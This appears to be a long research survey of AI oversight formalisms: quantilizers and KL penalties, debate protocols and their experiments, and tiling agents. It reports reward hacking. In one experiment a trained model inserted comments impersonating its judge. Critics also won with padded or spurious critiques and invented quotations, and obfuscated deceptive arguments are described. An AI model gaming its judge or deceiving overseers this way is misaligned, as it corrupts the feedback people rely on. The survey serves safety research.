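The forum wiki page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a comment on a newsletter by the research group Forethought calls training one an open problem. The wiki page seems too pessimistic for language models and moderate values of $q$, because anyone can sample 10,000 answers, score them and pick one at random from the top 100. It is harder to use a very small $q$, or to train a network to behave this way without the extra sampling.

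### One disaster, two guarantees

Suppose some answers would be disastrous, and the reference policy gives one of them with probability one in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can raise this to at most one in ten thousand. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

Now take another policy that also diverges by 4.6 nats, but spends all of it on the disaster. It gives disastrous answers with probability $x$ and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers alone. Its divergence is

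$$x \log\frac{x}{10^{-6}} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-10^{-6}},$$

which equals 4.6 nats at $x \approx 0.38$. The same divergence thus allows a 38 percent chance of disaster, 3,800 times the quantilizer's limit. A 1 percent chance costs only 0.08 nats. The reason is that KL divergence counts the logarithm of the increase. Making the disaster 380,000 times as likely adds only 12.8 to that logarithm, whereas a quantilizer limits the increase itself.

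Developers have allowed divergences of this size. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone and adjusted the penalty to bring the divergence to 10 nats. A divergence that large would be enough to raise the disaster's probability to 76 percent.

Training would produce such a policy only if the disaster had a higher proxy reward than other answers, though the gap might not have to be large. If all other answers had the same proxy reward, the optimal policy would give the disaster a probability of 38 percent once its reward was $13.3\beta$ higher. Ziegler's team set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news summaries, which makes the required gap 1.33. In practice, other answers differ in reward too, and the optimal policy would also give more probability to the best of them,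 so the gap would need to be larger.

An accident at OpenAI showed that a KL penalty does little to constrain what a model's text is about. While Ziegler's team slept, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. When the team removed the penalty in a separate test, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly".

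### When errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty offers some protection, because the inequality behind Aouad's limit on reward gains also limits expected harm, provided that large harms are exponentially rare under the reference policy. When they are more common than that, the reference policy's average of $e^{\text{harm}}$ is infinite and the inequality no longer gives a limit.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a similar result for errors in the proxy reward. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

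For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy copies the reference policy, except that one answer in 1,000 has an error above 10,000. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference policy. A policy that gives one answer in 100,000 an error above a million gains as much with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. Neither policy is noticeably more useful than the reference policy, because almost all of their answers are unchanged. With an exponential tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$, the same changes would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

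Kwa and his coauthors also proved that weakening the penalty raises the optimum's true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails.

The bad case, which Kwa's team calls "catastrophic Goodhart", also affects quantilizers. The team analyzed ever stricter selection on the proxy, which amounts to a quantilizer with a shrinking $q$. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, the average true reward falls back to the base level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's. Taylor's limit on harm still holds for each $q$, but the designers take on more risk for no benefit as they shrink $q$.

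To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, the team scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used one of them to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring text found a very improbable sequence. Producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the two models tested, which had at most 7 billion parameters, but they are weaker evidence about errors in the rewards, which the experiment could not measure separately.

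The theorem shows that such bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, and they note that a bounded reward rules out the problem. They also suspect that real errors aren't independent of the true reward, which would remove the basis for the positive result. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

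### A stricter measure of departure

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They start from the observation that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary circumstances. Formally, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Measuring each reward in units of its standard deviation under that policy, they prove that

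$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under the new policy, minus 1. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. Unlike Taylor's theorem, this result can guarantee an improvement, but it needs an estimate of how good the proxy is, which the designers can't measure directly.

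The $\chi^2$ divergence averages the ratio itself, whereas KL divergence averages its logarithm, so $\chi^2$ penalizes a policy far more for making rare disasters more likely. The next table sets each limit to its value for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ and shows how much a policy within that limit could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster.

| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of disaster |
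|---|---|
| No answer more than 100 times as likely | 0.01 percent |
| $\chi^2$ divergence of 99 | About 1 percent |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | About 38 percent |

Laidlaw's team made a second change for agents that act over many steps, measuring how far two policies diverge in the situations they reach, not only in the actions they choose. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

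In that simulator, training without a penalty worsened the true reward from −72.6 to −599 (in thousands). The usual penalty on actions prevented the collapse but gave no improvement, at −73.4. Penalizing $\chi^2$ divergence over both situations and actions reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. KL divergence over both reached −48.9, so most of the improvement came from including situations in the penalty, rather than from switching to $\chi^2$. Including situations makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer, and there $\chi^2$ scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, well within the variation between runs. The results for each penalty use the weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer wouldn't have access to.

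### Where the KL penalty came from

The penalty comes from control theory. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) credits Emanuel Todorov with introducing, in 2006, problems in which a controller is penalized for reaching bad states and for the KL divergence between the controlled system and its natural behavior. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that the solution is the natural behavior multiplied by exponentiated costs, then normalized. This is the RLHF optimum with costs in place of rewards, and it predates quantilizers by several years.

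Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought this method to generative models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory while penalizing KL divergence from the original network. The share of notes in overly repetitive passages fell from 63 percent to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. They wanted the penalty partly because hand-written rewards are often unreliable, which was also Taylor's concern. They saw this in a second experiment, where a model designing drug molecules scored well by producing implausibly long carbon chains. They cite Todorov, Kappen and others for the method, but not Taylor.

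Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the penalty to chatbots, again describing it as KL control. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow these two papers. They used the penalty to keep the model's output varied, coherent and within the range where the reward model was valid. They don't cite Taylor either. Ouyang's group followed Ziegler's.

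The documented history of the KL penalty therefore runs from control theory through music and dialogue to RLHF, without quantilizers. Several of Ziegler's coauthors, including Paul Christiano, worked on AI safety and may well have known Taylor's proposal. It may have influenced them informally, but the KL penalty was already available without it, so this looks like convergence. In another case of convergence, according to Carey, a 2017 paper on robot planning rediscovered quantilization independently.

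### Current use of the penalty

Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty, but some recipes for reasoning models have weakened or removed it. ByteDance's DAPO recipe (2025) drops it on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. Nvidia's ProRL recipe (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained.

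Resetting the reference policy to the latest model after each round of training lets the model move further from the original policy. If each round reaches its optimum with the same reward, $k$ rounds multiply the original probabilities by $e^{kr/\beta}$, just as one round would with a penalty $k$ times weaker. In the two-summary example, summary B would have a probability of 88 percent after five rounds, compared with 60 percent after one. Resets would undermine a quantilizer too, because three rounds with $q = 0.01$ can increase a probability a millionfold, enough to make the one-in-a-million disaster certain.

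Removing the KL penalty can matter even when its weight $\beta$ is small. Suppose a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the reference policy passes with probability $s$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to passing answers, which is a quantilizer with $q = s$. For any positive $\beta$, the optimal policy makes no answer more than $1/s$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If $s$ is 5 percent, the largest possible increase is 20-fold. When $\beta$ is zero, every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that always uses the same rare exploit.

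That guarantee applies to the ideal optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Ziegler's team found a significant gap after 2 million training episodes, though longer training largely closed it. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning may stay near its starting point. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), which found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions closer to the original model than supervised training does, and that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much the model forgets about its old tasks. These findings concern typical behavior and forgetting, and they don't limit how likely a rare exploit can become.

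### The five tests

Quantilizers narrowly pass the test of whether other researchers have produced new results about them. Carey extended Taylor's guarantee and showed where it fails. He also cites a 2017 paper by Everitt and others that analyzes quantilization for multi-step decisions. But the larger body of theory about KL penalties doesn't build on Taylor's definitions. Laidlaw's paper has a closely related purpose but mentions quantilizers only in a list of alternatives.

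Quantilizers fail the test of use by developers. The KL penalty is widely used, but it didn't come from work on quantilizers and lacks their guarantee. Best-of-$n$ sampling has the guarantee, but developers can use it without knowing that, and the method doesn't depend on Taylor's theorem about quantilizers.

The experimental record is thin and mixed. Carey's three small tasks support quantilizers over unrestricted optimization, but not reliably over imitation.

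The mathematics of quantilizers survives unchanged in a small literature and is still the clearest way to see what a KL penalty leaves out. In training practice, only the general idea of staying near a trusted policy persists, and control theorists already had that idea.

Taylor's stated aim was an alternative to maximizers for limited optimization that could let people build systems that avoid strange and unanticipated shortcuts. She achieved this for single decisions where the base distribution is safe and the unknown effects can only do harm. The guarantee extends to agents that make long series of decisions only if they quantilize over whole courses of action, and nobody has yet shown how to do that at scale.

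## Complexity-theoretic models of debate

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how far a system can exploit a flawed reward, while debate is meant to make the reward itself more accurate. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. If each system reliably points out the other's mistakes, people could supervise work that is too long or too difficult for them to check alone.

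Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the rules of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who gave the most useful true information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his coauthors said that only experiments could settle whether this is true, but they gave a theoretical reason for optimism.

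### What a limited judge can settle

The theory replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Complexity theorists use this as a rough definition of what is feasible. They sort questions into classes, three of which matter most here:

- P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone.
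- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check. Solving a very large sudoku may be hard, but checking a completed one is easy.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally. The proof is short because it relies mostly on the textbook theorem that any PSPACE question can be rewritten in the form "Can Alice say something such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice can say something further such that … the judge says yes?", which describes a debate.

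Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are really 6. She has to say how many are in each half, and she claims 4 from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The 3 is wrong, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice then claims 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She claims 1 from 13 to 14 and 1 from 15 to 16. Bob picks 15 to 16, Alice has to name one of the two numbers as prime, and the judge checks that it isn't. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, this takes about 1,000 rounds, although the range contains $2^{1000}$ numbers.

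The 2018 paper also includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. Both players were search algorithms with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows that honesty has an advantage in one simple game. It doesn't test the theorem, which is about long arguments.

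### Debaters with limited computing power

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know the correct count for every interval. He can compute these counts because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose proofs may be exponentially long.

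They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge can find with reasonable effort. A debater builds one by picking a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, arguing that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeating this many times. The result is a long, plausible argument with a few errors, and even the debater doesn't know where they are.

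Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably knowing which one would require being able to factor the number. A common form of encryption relies on that being hard.

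A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. The physics debates were harder because honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps, so a rule against such arguments would exclude many true ones. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps each when less than half of each argument had been laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to favor the honest side.

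The 2018 theorem is still correct, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it is a poor guide to systems that anyone can train. Most of the apparent gain from debate disappears when the debaters are limited to polynomial time because, as Barnes and Christiano concluded, the judge can then trust only conclusions in MA. This class is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and make occasional errors.

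### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with no such limit. The paper also represented human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions.

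In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument with $T$ steps, the debaters need time proportional to about $T \log T$, but the number of human judgments doesn't grow with $T$.

Real people disagree, so a second version has Alice predict how they will answer. In the paper's example, she reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one, predicting that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

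Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long argument. The second version handles this by assuming that if the probability of every human answer changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgments then grows like $K^2$. For some arguments $K$ is as large as $T$, and the method saves work only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. The number of judgments can be large even when it doesn't grow with $T$. With $K = 1$, the published protocol checks Alice's prediction to within 1/600 and asks raters about the disputed step roughly 20 million times. A computer-checked version of the theorem has different constants, and the result is mainly useful for showing how the number of judgments grows.

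The protocol avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. For software, this would mean documenting every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The prime-counting debate was attractive because the debaters only ever described a tiny part of an enormous argument, and this protocol loses that advantage.

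### Estimating where an argument might be wrong

Prover-estimator debate brings back the splitting of questions into sub-claims but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Its inventors first published it in 2025, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits it into sub-claims.
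2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns reward when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she predicted, compared with either his later estimates or the human judgment. Suppose she offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and by only 1 after another round of the same kind, which earns her little reward.

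Bob could use the same caution against a correct argument, so the protocol needs a new assumption, *stability*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing the answer to each sub-claim with probability at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has $\rho = 4$. An argument that holds only if all $q$ of its sub-claims are true has $\rho = q$.

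An honest Alice earns a positive average reward if she has a stable argument and can answer all its sub-claims. If Alice is often wrong, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average reward lower, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol may therefore reject a true but unstable argument, which is safer than accepting a false one.

This guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. The bound on Bob's size grows like $2^{3q}$, a factor of about a billion for ten sub-claims. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him.

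The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was also wrong as stated, because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the theorem by using the overall probability of each sub-claim instead. They became coauthors of the July 2026 revision.

### Checking sub-claims at random

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice states her answers to all the sub-claims. If her conclusion depends too delicately on them, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

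The measure of delicacy is *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to stability. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

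Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim she answered wrongly with probability at least $1/\rho$, without knowing which answers are wrong.

Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers support a claim, and Alice says that 66 do. If most don't, at most 49 papers support the claim, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 makes the sensitivity 66/17, or just under 4. If Alice is wrong about the majority, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error by picking one of the 66 at random.

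Suppose that each paper's support depends in the same way on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more. Checking everything would mean checking $99^3 = 970{,}299$ claims at the lowest level. A single run of the debate follows one path down and catches a lie with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. Running the debate 64 times would catch a lie at least 63 percent of the time, and running it 300 times would catch it about 99 percent of the time.

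The saving depends on how easily a false sub-claim can overturn the argument. If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, and she is wrong about one of those 50, she loses her majority. The sensitivity is then 50, and three such levels would take on the order of 125,000 runs. If all 99 sub-claims must be true, as with the steps of a mathematical proof, the sensitivity is 99 and there is no saving. Brown-Cohen and his coauthors on the prover-estimator paper suggest handling mathematical sub-claims with computer-checked proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

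Honesty is now a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, and Bob's sampling rule works against any Alice. The guarantee also holds for each question rather than only on average.

It does require the human judge to be right about the lowest-level claims. If the judge makes random errors on 5 percent of them, an honest Alice would lose 5 percent of runs and a liar might lose only 6.4 percent, so telling them apart reliably would take roughly 3,000 runs. Systematic errors are worse, because more runs don't average them out.

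### The limits of black-box judgment

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. If every step of a $d$-level argument has sensitivity at least $\rho$, any such protocol that reaches the right conclusion with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ needs at least $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ judgments. For three levels with a sensitivity of exactly 4 and an error rate of 10 percent, that means at least 52 judgments. Their protocol would need 147 runs to catch 90 percent of lies, which is within a factor of three of this lower bound.

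The proof shows that a checker who asks fewer questions will probably miss some small set of judgments that would reverse the conclusion. The count includes judgments that Bob predicts for himself, so shifting the work from people to Bob doesn't avoid the limit. The 2023 protocol could settle the three-level example with a single question to a person, but the debaters would still have to work through all 970,299 claims.

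To go further, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgment works. The proof of IP = PSPACE does something similar for ordinary computer programs. It relies on access to a program's code to show that a single untrusted system can convince a limited checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt this approach to people, though they leave open other ways of relaxing the black-box assumption.

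Human judgments may be related to one another. The proof reverses a chosen set of judgments and leaves all others unchanged, but a person who changed their mind about one study's methods would probably also change it about similar studies. A protocol that used such patterns could need fewer questions, but it would depend on the patterns being real.

### Training with a language-model judge

The best evidence that debate can help in training comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts provide the reward. The paper describes training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge.

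In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, Bob, who wrote a short critique for the judge to read. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

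| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check of the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and the automatic check. It also kept accuracy near its peak, while the baseline showed the familiar overoptimization. The baseline model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and was doing so in about 90 percent of cases by 30 percent of the way through training.

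Some of the debate version's stability may be due to slower learning rather than debate itself. It used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for Alice's solutions, so she may have had less opportunity to learn to hack the judge. Slower learning is a less plausible explanation for the higher peak.

Debate also created a new way to hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors in detail. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

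The judge's ability mattered too. When the judge's hidden reasoning was turned off and its visible answer was limited to fewer than 50 words, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level debate had reached with the normal judge.

In a separate test, the model playing Bob was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side it favored. The model learned this slowly, although it quickly learned to classify solutions accurately when it didn't have to persuade anyone. The ability to identify correct solutions was not enough to persuade the judge, which is a problem for the claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying.

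Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, in which debate raised accuracy on easier math problems but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to Wells's model having mastered most of the problems before training.

These experiments test the general idea of debate, but their results neither confirm nor refute the theorems. This is because the judge reads the whole solution, which isn't split into sub-claims, and makes errors that a debater can learn to exploit.

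### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026), two Harvard students, tried to implement a protocol backed by a theorem. They trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions about long passages, starting with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and later trying models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger language models judged the final sub-claims.

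Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its probabilities didn't reliably improve. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and its KL divergence from the starting model barely changed. In a published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level.

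Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically produce strategies that models can learn. The theorem leaves this question open, since it proves only that a good estimator exists. But their prover hardly changed during training, so it provides little evidence about what successful training would produce. They also blame the protocol's structure more than the size of their models, although their largest run covered only 120 training steps and they list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results don't refute the protocol.

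### Human and AI judges

Other researchers leave the debaters untrained and ask whether reading a debate helps a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found debate helps when the debaters have a text that the judge can't see, but not consistently otherwise. A 2026 study by Elasky and others found that debate helped weak judges only when the debaters were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones.

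Carro's team tested whether debate can overcome a judge's existing beliefs, which Irving and his coauthors listed as a danger in 2018. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technologies. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. In a comparison group that heard from a single AI adviser, which could argue for either side, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

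Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be due to chance.

The title overstates the contrast between people and models. The larger models started out much more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve. When the researchers used instructions to give half of them false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 percent. The people ended only a little above the 50 percent they would have scored by guessing, though their combined votes, weighted by confidence, were 65.3 percent accurate.

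These results matter for the theory because every theorem treats the judge's answers as the standard of truth. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 theoretical work by Voudouris and others showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Panels of varied judges might reduce that risk.

### The five tests

Debate clearly passes the test of whether others have produced new results with it. Irving or Brown-Cohen is an author of each main protocol described above, but researchers outside the original group found the error in the 2025 theorem and led the October 2026 paper. Li and colleagues also describe July 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi that replaces the two debaters with a single system for some problems with a black-box judge.

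Debate doesn't yet pass the test of use by developers. Google DeepMind's training runs were research. DeepSeek has trained a model for mathematics using a setup in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Li and colleagues call this debate-like, but the resemblance doesn't show that DeepSeek took the method from debate research. In 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched a *safety case* based on debate, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their plan relies on both theorems and experiments, and the prover-estimator paper says the plan still has many holes. No company has published a deployment decision based on it.

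Experiments have corrected the formalism more than they have confirmed it. The human debates of 2020 showed that the assumption of unlimited debaters hid a serious problem, and the later theorems are attempts to solve it. The DeepMind results support the general idea under careful restrictions. Nobody has yet successfully tested the prover-estimator protocol or the October 2026 protocol, and the Harvard attempt failed before it could test the guarantee.

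The mathematics has held up well. The 2026 papers still model debate as a game between two provers and a limited verifier, and measure success by the class of problems the verifier can settle. The original PSPACE theorem is now mainly a starting point. Training experiments usually keep only the competition between two debaters from the formal model.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei achieved their immediate aims of describing debate's theoretical and practical properties and planning experiments. Their larger goal was a game whose best strategies produce honest information far beyond what the judge could work out alone. Theory now supports this for arguments that don't depend too delicately on their parts, if the judge is reliable. Experiments haven't yet shown it for any problem that people couldn't check in some other way.

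## Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

The oldest of the nine formalisms concerns an AI system that rewrites itself or builds a successor without the human judge that debate relies on. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI asked when an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that does the same. They called such agents *tiling* agents because, if each generation can approve the next, the design repeats like tiles across a floor. The obvious way to specify one conflicts with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, and this conflict is called the Löbian obstacle.

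### Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, so one can encode it as a number. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, which PA can express. The notation $\square\varphi$ stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of $\varphi$".

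Most mathematicians think that whatever PA proves is true, so they accept $\square\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$. Löb showed that PA proves this implication only when it also proves $\varphi$. As Levine notes, taking $\varphi$ to be a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself and says "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$".

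1. If PA proves $\psi$, it also proves that $\psi$ is provable, and from those two statements it proves $\varphi$. PA can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves $\square\psi \to \square\varphi$.
2. By assumption PA proves $\square\varphi \to \varphi$, so it proves $\square\psi \to \varphi$.
3. That is exactly what $\psi$ says, so PA has proved $\psi$.
4. PA therefore also proves $\square\psi$, and by step 2 it proves $\varphi$.

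The same argument works for any stronger theory with a computable list of axioms.

### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

Suppose an agent runs a power station and takes an action only if its theory $T$ proves that the action keeps the reactor from melting down. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, since working them all out in advance would make the successor pointless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a requirement, the *Vingean principle*: an agent has to be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. The agent therefore reasons in general terms:

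1. The successor will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. So $T$ will have proved that whatever the successor does is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The last step moves from "$T$ proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". To make that move for every action, $T$ has to prove $\square\varphi \to \varphi$ for every sentence $\varphi$ of the form "action $b$ is safe". By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves that every action is safe, including withdrawing all the control rods at once. If $T$ proves the implication for all sentences, it also proves that 0 = 1.

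A proof-based agent that uses a sound theory therefore can't approve an exact copy of itself by this argument, even though the copy would be as safe as the original.

### Two repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair uses a sequence of theories. Let $T_0$ be PA, let $T_1$ be PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that reasons with $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, because it assumes whatever $T_2$ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. The agent that uses $T_0$ can't approve any successor that works this way.

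The agents may get faster, but each one can prove less than its predecessor. A designer who wants a thousand generations has to start at $T_{1000}$ or higher, and the first agent still can't approve a successor that reasons as well as it does.

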